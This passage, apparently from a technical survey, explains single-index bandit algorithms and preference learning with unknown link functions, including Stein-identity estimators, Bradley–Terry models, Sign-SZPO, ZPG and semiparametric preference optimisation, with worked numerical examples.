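Statisticians call $S$ the *score function*, although it has nothing to do with the linear score $x\cdot\theta$. It depends only on which films exist, not on how much people like them. If the noise in the response $y$ averages to zero for every film, then

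$$E[y\,S(X)] = -\int f(x\cdot\theta)\,\nabla p(x)\,dx = \int \nabla f(x\cdot\theta)\;p(x)\,dx = b\,\theta, \qquad b = E[f'(X\cdot\theta)] .$$

The middle step is integration by parts, which requires $f(x\cdot\theta)\,p(x)$ to vanish far from the centre. The last step uses the chain rule, by which the gradient of $f(x\cdot\theta)$ always points along $\theta$, whatever the shape of $f$. So the average product of the response and $S$ equals the true weights multiplied by $b$, the average slope of $f$.

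For independent standard normal features, $\log p(x)$ is $-\tfrac12(x_1^2+\dots+x_d^2)$ plus a constant, so $S(x) = x$. Take two such features with weights $\theta = (0.6, 0.8)$, and suppose that a viewer reports "liked" with probability $\Phi(x\cdot\theta)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The score $x\cdot\theta$ is then standard normal too, and the average slope is $1/(2\sqrt\pi) \approx 0.282$. The learner multiplies each report (1 or 0) by the film's features and averages the results, which approach

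$$0.282 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.169,\ 0.226).$$

The ratio of 3 to 4 is correct, although the learner never used $\Phi$. After 1,000 reports, the estimated direction is typically off by about 4.5 degrees. For these features, the first pass of Isotron computes the same average, except that it subtracts $\bar y$ from each response.

Kang and colleagues also cut off extreme values of $y\,S(x)$ so that a few outliers can't dominate the average. They prove that the error after $n$ examples is then of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ up to logarithmic factors, the same as in ordinary linear regression.

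### Two algorithms for an increasing curve

Kang and colleagues study a bandit problem in which the learner chooses one of $K$ new options in every round, with features drawn independently from $p$. They give two algorithms for an increasing $f$.

*STOR* chooses at random for the first $(dT)^{2/3}$ rounds, up to a logarithmic factor, and estimates $\theta$ by Stein's identity. It then always picks the option with the highest estimated score. With ten features and 100,000 rounds, it explores for about 10,000 rounds. As with the film service's interviews, $n$ exploratory rounds give total regret of order $n + T/\sqrt n$, and the best choice of $n$ makes this of order $T^{2/3}$.

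*ESTOR* explores at random only in a first short phase. Each later phase is twice as long as the one before, and in it the learner picks the option that looks best according to data from the previous phase. Those data no longer follow the density $p$, because the learner favoured high scores. But it knows exactly how it chose. If $F$ is the distribution function of the estimated score $x\cdot\hat\theta$, the chosen options have the density

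$$K\,p(x)\,F(x\cdot\hat\theta)^{K-1},$$

since any of the $K$ options could have been the chosen one and the other $K-1$ must have scored lower. Stein's identity holds for this density too, with

$$S(x) - (K-1)\,\frac{F'(x\cdot\hat\theta)}{F(x\cdot\hat\theta)}\;\hat\theta$$

in place of $S(x)$. The learner can therefore learn from the rounds in which it is already trying to do well. This is possible because new options arrive in every round. Always picking the highest score restricts the features only along $\hat\theta$, and they keep varying at random in all other directions.

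A phase of $n$ rounds leaves an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. The next phase has $2n$ rounds, so this error adds regret of about $2n \times 1/\sqrt n$, which is of order $\sqrt n$. Because the phases double in length, the total regret is of the same order as the last phase's, $\sqrt T$. The full bound is $dK^{3/2}\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. Kang and colleagues show that for normally distributed features the factor $K^{3/2}$ shrinks to $\sqrt{\log K}$ when $K$ is large.

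### Curves that rise and fall

If $f$ need not be increasing, the option with the highest score may not have the highest mean feedback, so the learner must estimate $f$ as well as $\theta$. Kang and colleagues' *GSTOR* first estimates $\theta$ from $n$ random choices, then estimates $f$ from another $n$ by averaging the responses of options with similar estimated scores. For normally distributed features, the prediction error is of order $n^{-1/3}$, so the regret over $T$ rounds is of order $n + T n^{-1/3}$. This is smallest when $n$ is of order $T^{3/4}$, which makes the regret of order $T^{3/4}$ too.

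Dey, Bhore and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimal Regret for Single Index Bandits*, lower this to $T^{2/3}$ and drop the requirement that the features be normal. Their algorithm also estimates $\theta$ from random choices. It then cuts the range of scores into bins of width $w$ and treats each bin as one option of an ordinary bandit, without setting aside rounds to learn the whole curve. In each round it considers the bins that contain an option on offer and chooses from the one with the highest upper confidence bound, so it soon stops exploring poor parts of the curve. Treating all scores in a bin as equal adds about $w$ to the regret per round, or $Tw$ in total, and learning the values of the roughly $1/w$ bins adds about $\sqrt{T/w}$. The two terms are equal at $w = T^{-1/3}$, where each is $T^{2/3}$.

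They also prove that no algorithm can improve on $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case. In their hard cases, the curve is flat over a stretch of scores except for about $T^{1/3}$ small bumps, each pointing up or down. A bump's height can be at most on the order of its width, because the slope of $f$ is bounded. With a million rounds there are 100 bumps of height 0.005, so an upward bump is 0.01 better than a downward one. Telling which way a single bump points takes on the order of $1/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$ readings. If at most one of the 100 bumps points up, finding it takes about a million readings, which is the whole run. The learner loses up to 0.01 per round during that time, so its total loss is on the order of 10,000, or $T^{2/3}$.

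Such bumps couldn't hide the best option if $f$ were increasing. The learner would then need only the direction of $\theta$, and a reading anywhere on the scale would help to find it. Without monotonicity, a reading at one score gives almost no information about the curve elsewhere, so the learner has to search the scale piece by piece.

The table leaves out logarithmic factors. Its last column shows only the power of $T$, at 100,000 rounds.

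| Curve | Method | Regret in mean feedback | Power of $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, increasing | Filippi and others | $d\sqrt T$ | 316 |
| Unknown, increasing | STOR | $(dT)^{2/3}$ | 2,154 |
| Unknown, increasing | ESTOR | $dK^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | 316 |
| Unknown, any shape | GSTOR | $d^{3/8}\,T^{3/4}$ | 5,623 |
| Unknown, any shape | Dey and colleagues | $d^2\,T^{2/3}$ | 2,154 |
| Unknown, any shape | Lower bound for every method | $T^{2/3}$ | 2,154 |

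So for an increasing curve, not knowing $f$ doesn't change the rate. The two results for curves of any shape need more caution. Dey and colleagues' bound grows much faster with the number of features than GSTOR's. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is smaller only when $T$ exceeds $d^{19.5}$, or about $3\times10^{19}$ rounds for ten features. The lower bound relies on very large sets of options, so that every bump is available in every round. Over a million rounds, the learner in the proof has about 23,000 options each time. The bound doesn't rule out a better rate when the number of options is small and fixed.

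### What the simulations found

Kang and colleagues tested ESTOR on four increasing curves over 10,000 rounds, averaging 20 runs. The curves were $z$, $e^z$ (with counts as responses), $z^5$, and one that equals $z^2+2z$ for positive scores and $-z^2+2z$ for negative ones. ESTOR did about as well as the best method that knew the curve. When the competing methods assumed $z^5$ and the true curve was the quadratic one, or vice versa, their regret was much higher. ESTOR was hundreds of times faster than one competitor and thousands of times faster than another, since it only computes an average.

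Dey and colleagues used three curves that aren't monotone: $1-(z-1)^2$, $z e^{-z^2}$ and $\sin z + 0.3z$. Each round offered 20 options with ten standard normal features each, and they averaged each result over 30 runs. After 40,000 rounds, GSTOR's regret was up to ten times that of the binning algorithm. Multiplying the number of features by six multiplied the binning algorithm's regret by only 2.3.

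But the algorithm they tested differs from the one they analysed. Their theorem requires at least $d^2T^{2/3}$ exploratory rounds, which here is about 117,000, nearly three times the length of the run. In the experiments, the algorithm stopped exploring once its estimate of $\theta$ had settled, which took only 1.8% of the rounds for the first curve. On two real data sets, it explored for 21% to 29% of 10,000 rounds, while GSTOR explored for 79% to 89%. Much of the advantage may therefore come from stopping early, which GSTOR might also be able to do.

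### Unknown densities and separate curves

The Stein estimator can fail badly if the learner has the wrong density. In the example with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, suppose the two features have a correlation of −0.8, perhaps because films with more comedy have less action. The average of response times features is then proportional to

$$(0.6 - 0.8\times0.8,\;\; 0.8 - 0.8\times0.6) = (-0.04,\ 0.32).$$

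A learner that assumes independent features gives the first one a small negative weight in a film's score. Dey and colleagues reply that recommendation services can estimate the distribution of features from their logs. But the regret bounds don't include the error in that estimate or cover options that somebody chooses strategically instead of at random.

Ma and Cai (2025), in *Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards*, use only the order of the responses, so their estimator does not need the density. For each candidate set of weights $v$, it counts the pairs of examples in which the higher response goes with the higher score $v\cdot x$, and it picks the $v$ with the highest count. Han introduced this method, *maximum rank correlation*, in 1987. Any strictly increasing transform of the responses leaves the count unchanged. Ma and Cai prove an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, the same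 as for the Stein estimator, without requiring $f$ to be smooth. But they assume that, of two examples, the one with the higher true score is at least as likely as the other to have the higher response, and that the features vary enough in every direction.

Their bandit problem is also different. The features describe the user, and each option $k$ has its own weights and its own curve, $f_k(v_k\cdot x)$. Scores of different options are then on different scales, and the learner has to estimate the curves to compare them. The regret depends on the smoothness $\beta$ of the curves (roughly, how many derivatives they have) and on a margin $\alpha$. The chance that the two best options for a random user differ by less than $\delta$ is at most of order $\delta^\alpha$. For a fixed number of features and up to logarithms, the best possible regret is of order

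$$T^{\,1-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{2\beta+1}}$$

over a wide range of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ it is $T^{2/3}$ if near-ties can be common ($\alpha=0$) and $T^{1/3}$ if they are rare ($\alpha=1$). So when each option has its own curve, the rate can be as slow as for a shared curve of any shape, even though higher scores tend to give higher responses. (The proof of the lower bound does use some mean curves that aren't increasing.)

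The algorithm has to know $\beta$. Ma and Cai prove that when $\alpha = 1$, a method with the optimal rate for $\beta=2$ has a worst-case regret at $\beta=1$ that is too high by a factor of order $T^{4/15}$, or about 20 at 100,000 rounds. A learner can estimate $\beta$ if the curves are about equally rough at every level of magnification.

Arya, Bhattacharjee and Sriperumbudur (2026), in *Kernel Single-Index Bandits*, also give each option its own weights and curve, but they use Stein's identity and assume that the density is known. Their learner usually picks the option that looks best and otherwise picks one at random. It divides each observation by the probability of the choice that produced it, to correct for choosing some options more often than others. They prove regret bounds, which are of order $\sqrt T$ under additional conditions on the curves, and show that confidence intervals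 for the weights and for points on the curves are valid in the long run. A doctor comparing treatments could use the intervals to judge which patient characteristics matter. *Batched Single-Index Global Multi-Armed Bandits with Covariates* (2025) uses a model between the two, in which all options share the weights but each has its own curve.

### When the average slope is zero

Stein's identity gives no information if the average slope $b$ is zero, as it is for standard normal features and $f(z) = z^2$, where positive and negative slopes cancel. Ma and Cai show that rank correlation also fails for this curve. Reversing the sign of every feature leaves the responses unchanged but reverses the order of the scores, so every direction gets the same count.

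The curve $z^2$ is not hopeless, though. For standard normal features, integrating by parts twice gives

$$E[y\,x_jx_k] = E[f''(X\cdot\theta)]\,\theta_j\theta_k \qquad (j\neq k),$$

and a similar equation for $j=k$ after subtracting $E[y]$. These products determine $\theta$ up to its sign, which doesn't matter for a symmetric curve. Dey and colleagues leave it as an open problem whether a bandit algorithm can do without a non-zero average slope.

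For a strictly increasing $f$, the average slope is positive, but it can be very small if most options lie where the curve is nearly flat.

### Small losses in feedback, large losses in latent reward

The regret bounds measure lost feedback, which is what matters to a business that is paid per click. If $f$ is the response of a sensor or a rater, the latent reward $x\cdot\theta$ matters instead, and where $f$ is flat, a large loss of latent reward causes only a small loss of feedback. Suppose $f$ is logistic and two films have latent rewards of 9 and 6. Their mean feedback is 0.9999 and 0.9975. A learner that shows the worse film in all 100,000 rounds loses 300,000 in latent reward but only about 235 in feedback, which is less than $\sqrt T \approx 316$.

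If the slope of $f$ is at least $\kappa$ over the whole range of scores, latent regret is at most $1/\kappa$ times the regret in feedback. For the logistic curve and scores up to 9, that factor is about 8,100.

The linear formula allows a better guarantee, because the learner can find the weights where the curve is steep and use them where it is flat. Write the Stein estimate as $\hat\theta = b\,\theta + e$, where $e$ is its error. The learner chose $x_t$ because $x_t\cdot\hat\theta \ge x_*\cdot\hat\theta$, and rearranging gives

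$$(x_*-x_t)\cdot\theta \;\le\; \frac{(x_t-x_*)\cdot e}{b} .$$

The latent loss therefore depends on the average slope over the options the learner has sampled, not on the slope near the best ones. STOR's data come from random choices, so its latent regret also grows like $T^{2/3}$ as long as $b$ isn't tiny.

ESTOR gains less from this because it learns from the options it ranks highest, and those are on the flat part of a saturating curve. With $f(z) = \Phi(z+2)$, standard normal scores and 20 options per round, the average slope is 0.10 over random options but about 0.0008 over the best option of each round. Once ESTOR chooses well, the signal in its data is more than a hundred times weaker. If the goal is high latent reward, a learner may therefore do better to keep making some random choices, even though they increase its regret measured in feedback.

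The two goals conflict outright when the curve rises and then falls. Dey and colleagues' first test curve, $1-(z-1)^2$, peaks at a score of 1. An option with a score of 1 has mean feedback of 1, and one with a score of 3 has mean feedback of −3. An algorithm with low regret in feedback learns to choose the first, and so loses 2 in latent reward whenever both are available.

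## Comparisons with an unknown link between reward and choice

People often find it easier to say which of two films they prefer than to rate either one. Developers of language models make use of this by showing a person, or another model, two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. The usual assumption is that a judge who sees answers with latent rewards $r_1$ and $r_0$ picks the first with probability

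$$\sigma(r_1 - r_0),$$

where the link function $\sigma$ is increasing. As in a single-index model, the learner sees the latent quantity only through a curve, but that quantity is now a difference between two rewards. Equal answers make the choice a coin toss, so $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$, and since one of the two answers has to win, $\sigma(-x) = 1-\sigma(x)$.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Nearly all work on preference feedback uses the logistic link, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The resulting model is called the *Bradley–Terry model*, and it gives the same choice probabilities as the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. The Elo ratings of chess players are also based on it.

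Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain that the model assumes each judge adds a private bias to the reward of each answer and picks the answer with the higher total. The link is then the distribution function of the difference between two biases. If the biases are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, their difference is logistic and the result is the Bradley–Terry model. If they are normal, the link is the normal distribution function, which gives Thurstone's model from the 1920s.

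A learner that knows $\sigma$ can invert it. If the first answer wins a share $p$ of its comparisons with the second, the difference in reward under the logistic link is

$$r_1 - r_0 = \sigma^{-1}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The model depends only on differences between rewards, so comparisons determine the rewards only up to an added constant. With $n$ comparisons between two answers, the standard error of the estimated difference is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability that one of them wins. For 100 comparisons, this is 0.2 when the answers are equally good and 1.0 when one wins 99% of the time, because the curve relating reward difference to choice probability is nearly flat there.

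Chatbot Arena has plenty of data for this kind of estimate. Sun and colleagues cite 1.7 million comparisons between 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. A developer who trains a *reward model*, a network that predicts how good an answer is, typically has only one comparison per answer. The network therefore has to predict each answer's reward from its features, using what it learned from other answers. Training adjusts the network until its implied choice probabilities fit the observed choices. Sun and colleagues prove that the predicted differences in reward converge to the true ones if the true reward is a smooth enough function of the features. Their error bound also grows where one answer nearly always wins.

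### What a wrong link does to the rewards

Suppose three answers X, Y and Z are worth 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and the real link is a straight line, $\sigma(x) = 0.5 + x/2$. X beats Y in 70% of comparisons and Z in 90%. A learner that assumes the logistic link converts these shares into differences of 0.85 and 2.20. If nobody has compared Y with Z directly, it estimates that Y is better than Z by 1.35 and that X is better than Y by only 0.85, although the two true gaps are equal.

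The learned scale still puts X, Y and Z in the right order, but it gets averages wrong. A policy that gives X half the time and Z half the time is truly worth as much as one that always gives Y. On the learned scale, with X at zero, the mixture is worth −1.10 and Y is worth −0.85, so the learner prefers Y and would still prefer it if the mixture were slightly better.

Direct comparisons of Y and Z would reveal the mistake. Y would win 70% of them, and under the logistic link two reward differences of 0.85 make X beat Z 84% of the time, not 90%. Because reward differences must add up, comparisons contain information about the link that separate ratings don't.

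### When outcomes are random

A policy usually produces different outcomes each time, and a judge who compares two policies sees one outcome from each. Let policy A pay 1 with probability 0.4 and 0.4 otherwise, a mean of 0.64, and let policy B always pay 0.5. With the straight-line link, A's outcome of 1 beats B with probability 0.75 and its outcome of 0.4 beats B with probability 0.45. A therefore wins

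$$0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times 0.45 = 57\%$$

of comparisons. If the judge instead almost always notices which outcome is better, so that $\sigma$ is close to a step, A wins only when it pays 1, which is 40% of the time. A majority vote then selects B, and a learner that follows it loses 0.14 per round.

The curvature of $\sigma$ causes this failure, as curvature did for distortions of single rewards, so a logistic link can fail in the same way. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-\gamma x})$, A wins the majority when $\gamma$ is below about 16, and B wins it above that.

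Some researchers define the best policy as the one that wins the most comparisons, and by that definition B is better under the step link. If the goal is to maximize average latent reward, one remedy is to have the judge compare averages of several outcomes from each policy. The average of two outcomes from A exceeds 0.5 unless both are 0.4, so A wins $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$ of these comparisons even with a step link. With averages of 20 outcomes, it wins 98%.

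### Moving by the sign of a majority vote

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, built an algorithm for reinforcement learning on this idea. A policy with $d$ parameters $\theta$ acts for $H$ steps at a time, and each such run (a *trajectory*) has a total reward, its return, between 0 and $H$. The learner wants to raise the average return $V(\theta)$ but sees only choices. In each of $T$ updates, it does the following:

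1. Draw a random direction $v$ from a standard normal distribution and form the perturbed policy $\theta' = \theta + \mu v$, for a small $\mu$.
2. Generate $N$ pairs of batches, each with $D$ trajectories from the current policy and $D$ from the perturbed one.
3. Ask the judge which batch in each pair has the higher average return.
4. Move a step along $v$ if the perturbed policy wins most of the votes, and along $-v$ otherwise.

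For small $\mu$, the perturbation changes the average return by about $\mu\,\nabla V\cdot v$. If the vote is right, the learner therefore moves along $v$ when $v$ points uphill and along $-v$ when it points downhill. Averaged over all directions, the movement across the slope cancels, and what remains is

$$E\big[\operatorname{sign}(\nabla V\cdot v)\,v\big] = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\nabla V}{\|\nabla V\|} .$$

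The average step therefore points exactly along the gradient, although the learner never finds out how much better one policy is than the other.

The convergence proof needs a link that is strictly increasing and smooth with a positive slope at zero, and an average return that varies smoothly with the parameters. It also needs judges whose choice depends only on the difference between the two batch averages. Zhang and Ying then show that, with a suitable $\mu$, the expected length of the gradient at a randomly chosen iterate is of order

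$$\sqrt d\left(\sqrt{\frac HT} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_D}\right),$$

up to logarithms. The second term comes from errors in the majority vote. The third contains the *distinguishability limit* $\varepsilon_D$, roughly the smallest difference in average return above which the judge's choices are sure to favour the better policy. They prove that it is at most of order $H/\sqrt D$. It follows that halving the first term takes four times as many updates, while halving either of the others takes 16 times as many votes per update or batches 16 times as large.

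The learner can't avoid this limit by perturbing the policy more strongly. A larger $\mu$ makes the two policies easier to tell apart, but it also makes the linear approximation less accurate, so the best $\mu$ balances the two errors.

Zhang and Ying illustrate the limit with single trajectories and a step link. One policy always earns 1. The other earns 2 with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise takes a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.2 and nothing the rest of the time. The second policy averages $1+\varepsilon$, so it is better for any $\varepsilon > 0$, but it wins only $0.2 + 0.8\,\varepsilon$ of the comparisons, which is a majority only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.375. The threshold is 0.277 with the standard logistic link and zero with a linear link. A steeper link thus makes individual comparisons more reliable, but it can also make the majority wrong for a wider range of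 policies.

The theorem guarantees that the gradient becomes small, so small changes to the policy no longer help much. It does not bound regret, because the policy may be on a plateau or at a local peak far below the best one. Feng and Fu (2025) prove regret of order $\sqrt T$ in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, for a learner that knows the link and whose set of candidate value functions contains the true one. Their bound grows as a power of the inverse of the link's smallest slope. For the logistic link and returns that differ by up to 10, that inverse is about 22,000.

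### Can people judge averages?

The theorem is informative only when the batches are large, and Zhang and Ying concede that people may not be able to add up the returns of a large batch accurately. The effect depends on the kind of mistake people make. If a judge forms a noisy impression of each batch's average, the noise only makes the link flatter, and more votes compensate for it. But a judge might pair up the outcomes and count which batch wins more pairs. In the example with policies A and B, A's outcomes win 40% of the pairs, so larger batches would make this judge more certain that B is better. A judge who remembers mainly the worst outcome in each batch would also prefer B. None of Zhang and Ying's experiments involve people, so they don't show which of these descriptions is closest to how people judge.

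When the outcomes are numbers, a learner can average them itself, but then it wouldn't need a judge. A service could perhaps ask users to judge longer samples, such as a week of recommendations instead of a single film, if users can form an overall impression of a week.

### The same method with a known link

*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) introduced ZPG, the predecessor of Sign-SZPO. Like Sign-SZPO, ZPG perturbs the policy at random, but it asks $M$ judges about each pair of trajectories, estimates the share who prefer the one from the perturbed policy, and applies $\sigma^{-1}$ to get the difference in return. It then averages these differences and moves the policy along $v$ in proportion to the average.

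Because ZPG inverts the link for each pair before averaging, it doesn't need batches. For policies A and B and the straight-line link, the shares of 75% and 45% become differences of 0.5 and −0.1, whose average is $0.4\times0.5 - 0.6\times0.1 = 0.14$, the true gap. It does need several judges per pair, since a single vote gives a share of 0 or 1, where the logistic inverse is infinite. Its convergence bound is of order

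$$\frac{Hd}{T} + \frac{d^2\sqrt{\log M}}{\sqrt M} + \frac{Hd\sqrt d}{\sqrt N},$$

where $N$ is now the number of perturbations per update. The middle term is the error from inverting an estimated share.

ZPG can move towards the worse policy if it assumes the wrong link. Zhang and Ying argue that a wrong link affects only the size of its steps, not their direction, which is true for a single pair of trajectories but can fail for averages. Suppose judges follow a logistic link with $\gamma = 20$ and the learner assumes the straight line. It converts A's two outcomes into differences of about 1.0 and −0.76 from B. Their average is −0.06, so the learner moves towards B, the worse policy.

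### The robot-control experiments

Zhang and Ying compared both methods with three others on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Every method started from a policy that imitated an expert and made 1,000 updates. For each update, 101 simulated judges compared a single pair of trajectories ($N = D = 1$). The judges followed either the logistic link or a straight line cut off at 0 and 1, while every method that requires a link assumed the logistic one. The table gives the average return of the final policy over 50 runs.

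| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

(Online DPO is a version of direct preference optimisation, a method explained below. The evolution strategy keeps whichever of two policies the judges prefer.)

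With the correct link ZPG was slightly ahead, but with the wrong one it fell by 388 and 248 points, while Sign-SZPO fell by less than 50. Part of ZPG's drop may have come from the change of judges itself, since the evolution strategy, which assumes no link, also lost 415 points on Hopper when the judges changed. The linear judges were also less sensitive to small differences in return. The settings that Zhang and Ying report imply that the linear link's slope at zero was a third lower than the logistic link's on HalfCheetah and a fifth lower on Hopper. An extra run of ZPG with the correct linear link would have separated the effect of assuming the wrong link from the effect of changing the judges.

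The robot tests also leave out the hardest part of the problem. As Zhang and Ying point out, the robots' movements are mostly deterministic, so a single trajectory is a good guide to a policy's average. They also tested a grid world where random moves replaced half of the agent's chosen ones. Sign-SZPO again did about as well as the best competitors under the logistic link and learned faster than ZPG under the linear one. But a linear link is the case in which random outcomes don't mislead the majority. A test with very sharp judges and skewed rewards would show whether the distinguishability limit matters in practice.

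### When the order is enough

A common way to use a reward model is to sample several answers to a prompt and show the user the one with the highest score. Replacing every score $\hat r$ with $h(\hat r)$, for any increasing $h$, doesn't change which answer scores highest. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model only needs *order consistency*, meaning that it ranks any two answers in the same order as the true reward.

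The link can be unknown, and can even differ from pair to pair, as long as judges pick the better answer more than half the time. With enough data, the ranking that agrees with the most choices is the true one. The argument is the same as in Menon and colleagues' result on label errors that vary between items.

Sun and colleagues also give a guarantee for a model that agrees with the judges imperfectly. If the model matches at least a share $1-\delta\epsilon$ of their choices, and the judges are accurate enough on all but a share $\kappa$ of pairs, it ranks at least a share $1-4\epsilon-\kappa-\delta$ of pairs correctly. These conditions are hard to meet. For $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the judges have to be right 97% of the time and the model has to match 99.75% of their choices, but the guaranteed share of correctly ranked pairs is only $0.75-\kappa$. In one of the paper's examples, moderately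 skilled judges are right about 67% of the time, and no model can match nearly all of their choices on new data.

Sun and colleagues propose a simple alternative to Bradley–Terry training: train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single answer whether it won its comparison. If the opponents are random answers to the same prompt, an answer with reward $r$ wins with probability $E[\sigma(r - r')]$, where $r'$ is the opponent's reward and $\sigma$ is the link. This probability increases with $r$ for any increasing link, so the classifier's scores rank the answers to any one prompt correctly. They don't rank answers to different prompts, because a mediocre answer wins often when its opponents are poor. Sun and colleagues tested reward models in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and report that the classifiers are an effective and more flexible alternative.

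### When the spacing matters

Knowing the order of the rewards is not enough to choose the best policy when one policy has to serve many prompts and a gain on some comes with a loss on others. Suppose one policy gives answers with a reward of 0.6 to each of two equally common prompts, and another gives answers with rewards of 1 and 0.1. The first policy is better on average, at 0.60 compared with 0.55. A reward model that has learned the squares of the rewards ranks all four answers correctly, but it gives the two policies average scores of 0.36 and 0.505, so the second policy scores higher.

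Spacing also matters when training includes a Kullback–Leibler penalty with weight $\beta$, as most versions of GRPO do, for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the original model. The best policy for a prompt $x$ is then

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} .$$

If three answers are equally likely at first and have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, then at $\beta = 1$ the new policy gives them 9%, 24% and 67% of the probability. With learned rewards of 0, 1.5 and 2, which rank the answers the same way, it gives them 8%, 35% and 57%.

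Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, works out how much a learner can do in this setting without knowing the link. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \lambda(x),$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the same for all answers to a prompt. In a comparison of two answers $\lambda(x)$ cancels, so the choice probability is an increasing function of the difference between their log-ratios. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a standard way to train language models, uses this to fit the policy straight to the choices, with the logistic function as the link. Kallus leaves the function unknown. The result is a single-index model in which the policy itself determines the index, and a neural network can take the place of the linear formula.

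If the developer sets a limit on the average divergence instead of choosing $\beta$, the learner needs the rewards only up to a positive scale and a separate shift for each prompt. Comparisons can determine that much, because reward differences add up. Suppose that true differences $m(u)$ explain the choices as well as fitted differences $u$ do, for some increasing function $m$. Take three answers where the first is better than the second by $u$ and the second is better than the third by $v$, on the fitted scale. Both sets of differences have to add up, so

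$$m(u+v) = m(u) + m(v).$$

The only increasing functions with this property for all $u$ and $v$ are those that multiply their input by a constant. The argument requires at least three possible answers per prompt and a wide variety of differences. It also requires judges who make mistakes, since a perfect judge reveals only the order of the answers.

### Three ways to learn without the link

Kallus proposes three learners, including PSPO and OSPO. PSPO alternates between fitting the link and improving the policy, much as Isotron alternates between its curve and its weights. With enough data, PSPO finds the right policy, but no convergence rate is known. OSPO estimates the link as a smooth curve and constructs its objective so that small errors in the curve have only a second-order effect. Its error after $n$ comparisons shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for simple policy classes, up to logarithmic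 factors, and more slowly for richer classes.

RSPO adjusts the policy without estimating the link. It takes two comparisons at a time, one that the second answer won and one that it lost, and adjusts the policy so that the index is higher in the one it won. This amounts to maximising the AUC, and RSPO's error also falls like $1/\sqrt n$ for simple classes. In one richer case where the rates of both methods are known, OSPO's error falls like $n^{-1/4}$ and RSPO's only like $n^{-1/12}$.

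In a simulation with ten possible actions and 1,000 comparisons per run, Kallus built the link between reward and choice by mixing two logistic curves shifted by $s$ in opposite directions. At $s = 1.5$ the link is almost flat near zero, so when two actions differ in reward by 0.5, the better one wins only 51% of comparisons. All the methods did well with the ordinary logistic link. As $s$ grew, DPO got worse, OSPO stayed the best, and PSPO's reward was lower than OSPO's but changed little. RSPO also got worse, because its practical version replaces the AUC with a logistic approximation.

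A small test with the language model Qwen3-0.6B gave similar results. Another model's scores served as the true reward for answers to 5,000 prompts, and the choices were again simulated. DPO did worse as the link moved further from the logistic, and RSPO was the most stable alternative. Because there were only four repetitions, Kallus advises reading the result qualitatively.

A learner could also require only that the policy's log-ratios favour the winner of each comparison. Kallus explains that this isn't enough for a flexible policy, because many different rewards have differences with the same signs but lead to different policies. Sign-SZPO also uses only signs, but they are signs of differences between averages, which depend on the spacing of the rewards.

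### How well the logistic link fits

The theoretical case for the logistic link is weak. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry from a model in which each answer's quality is uncertain, but only as the special case where the difference in quality follows a logistic distribution with a scale of exactly 1. The empirical arguments mostly compare the logistic link with the normal link. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* repeats a common view that the logistic link fits real comparisons better because its heavier tails allow for more upsets. Zhang and Ying say that both links are often the most accurate when the options are close in value.

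The logistic and normal links are hard to tell apart because, after rescaling, they never differ by more than one percentage point. A learner would need about 10,000 comparisons at a single reward difference to detect even the largest gap. The relative difference is greater at the extremes. When the normal link gives the weaker option a 0.13% chance of winning, the rescaled logistic link gives it 0.6%.

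*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) estimates the link from the data. The method starts with the logistic link, fits a rating for each player, replaces the link with the best-fitting never-decreasing curve, and repeats. On results from Premier League football, Major League Baseball and the men's tennis tour, it could improve both the predicted win probabilities and the ranking. The fitted curve can have flat stretches, so two players with different ratings may come out exactly tied, and Yamasaki recommends ranking players by their average predicted chance of beating each of the others. The curve can also predict a probability of zero, which makes the usual logarithmic loss infinite if that outcome occurs.

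These are sports results, not preferences. With preferences, we can expect a poor fit when judges differ in how sensitive they are to reward. Suppose that every judge follows Bradley–Terry exactly, but half of them are four times as sensitive as the rest, with links of $\sigma(x)$ and $\sigma(4x)$. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 then wins 86% of the pooled comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 94%. A single logistic curve that matches the first figure predicts 97% for the second.

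## Raters who each use their own scale

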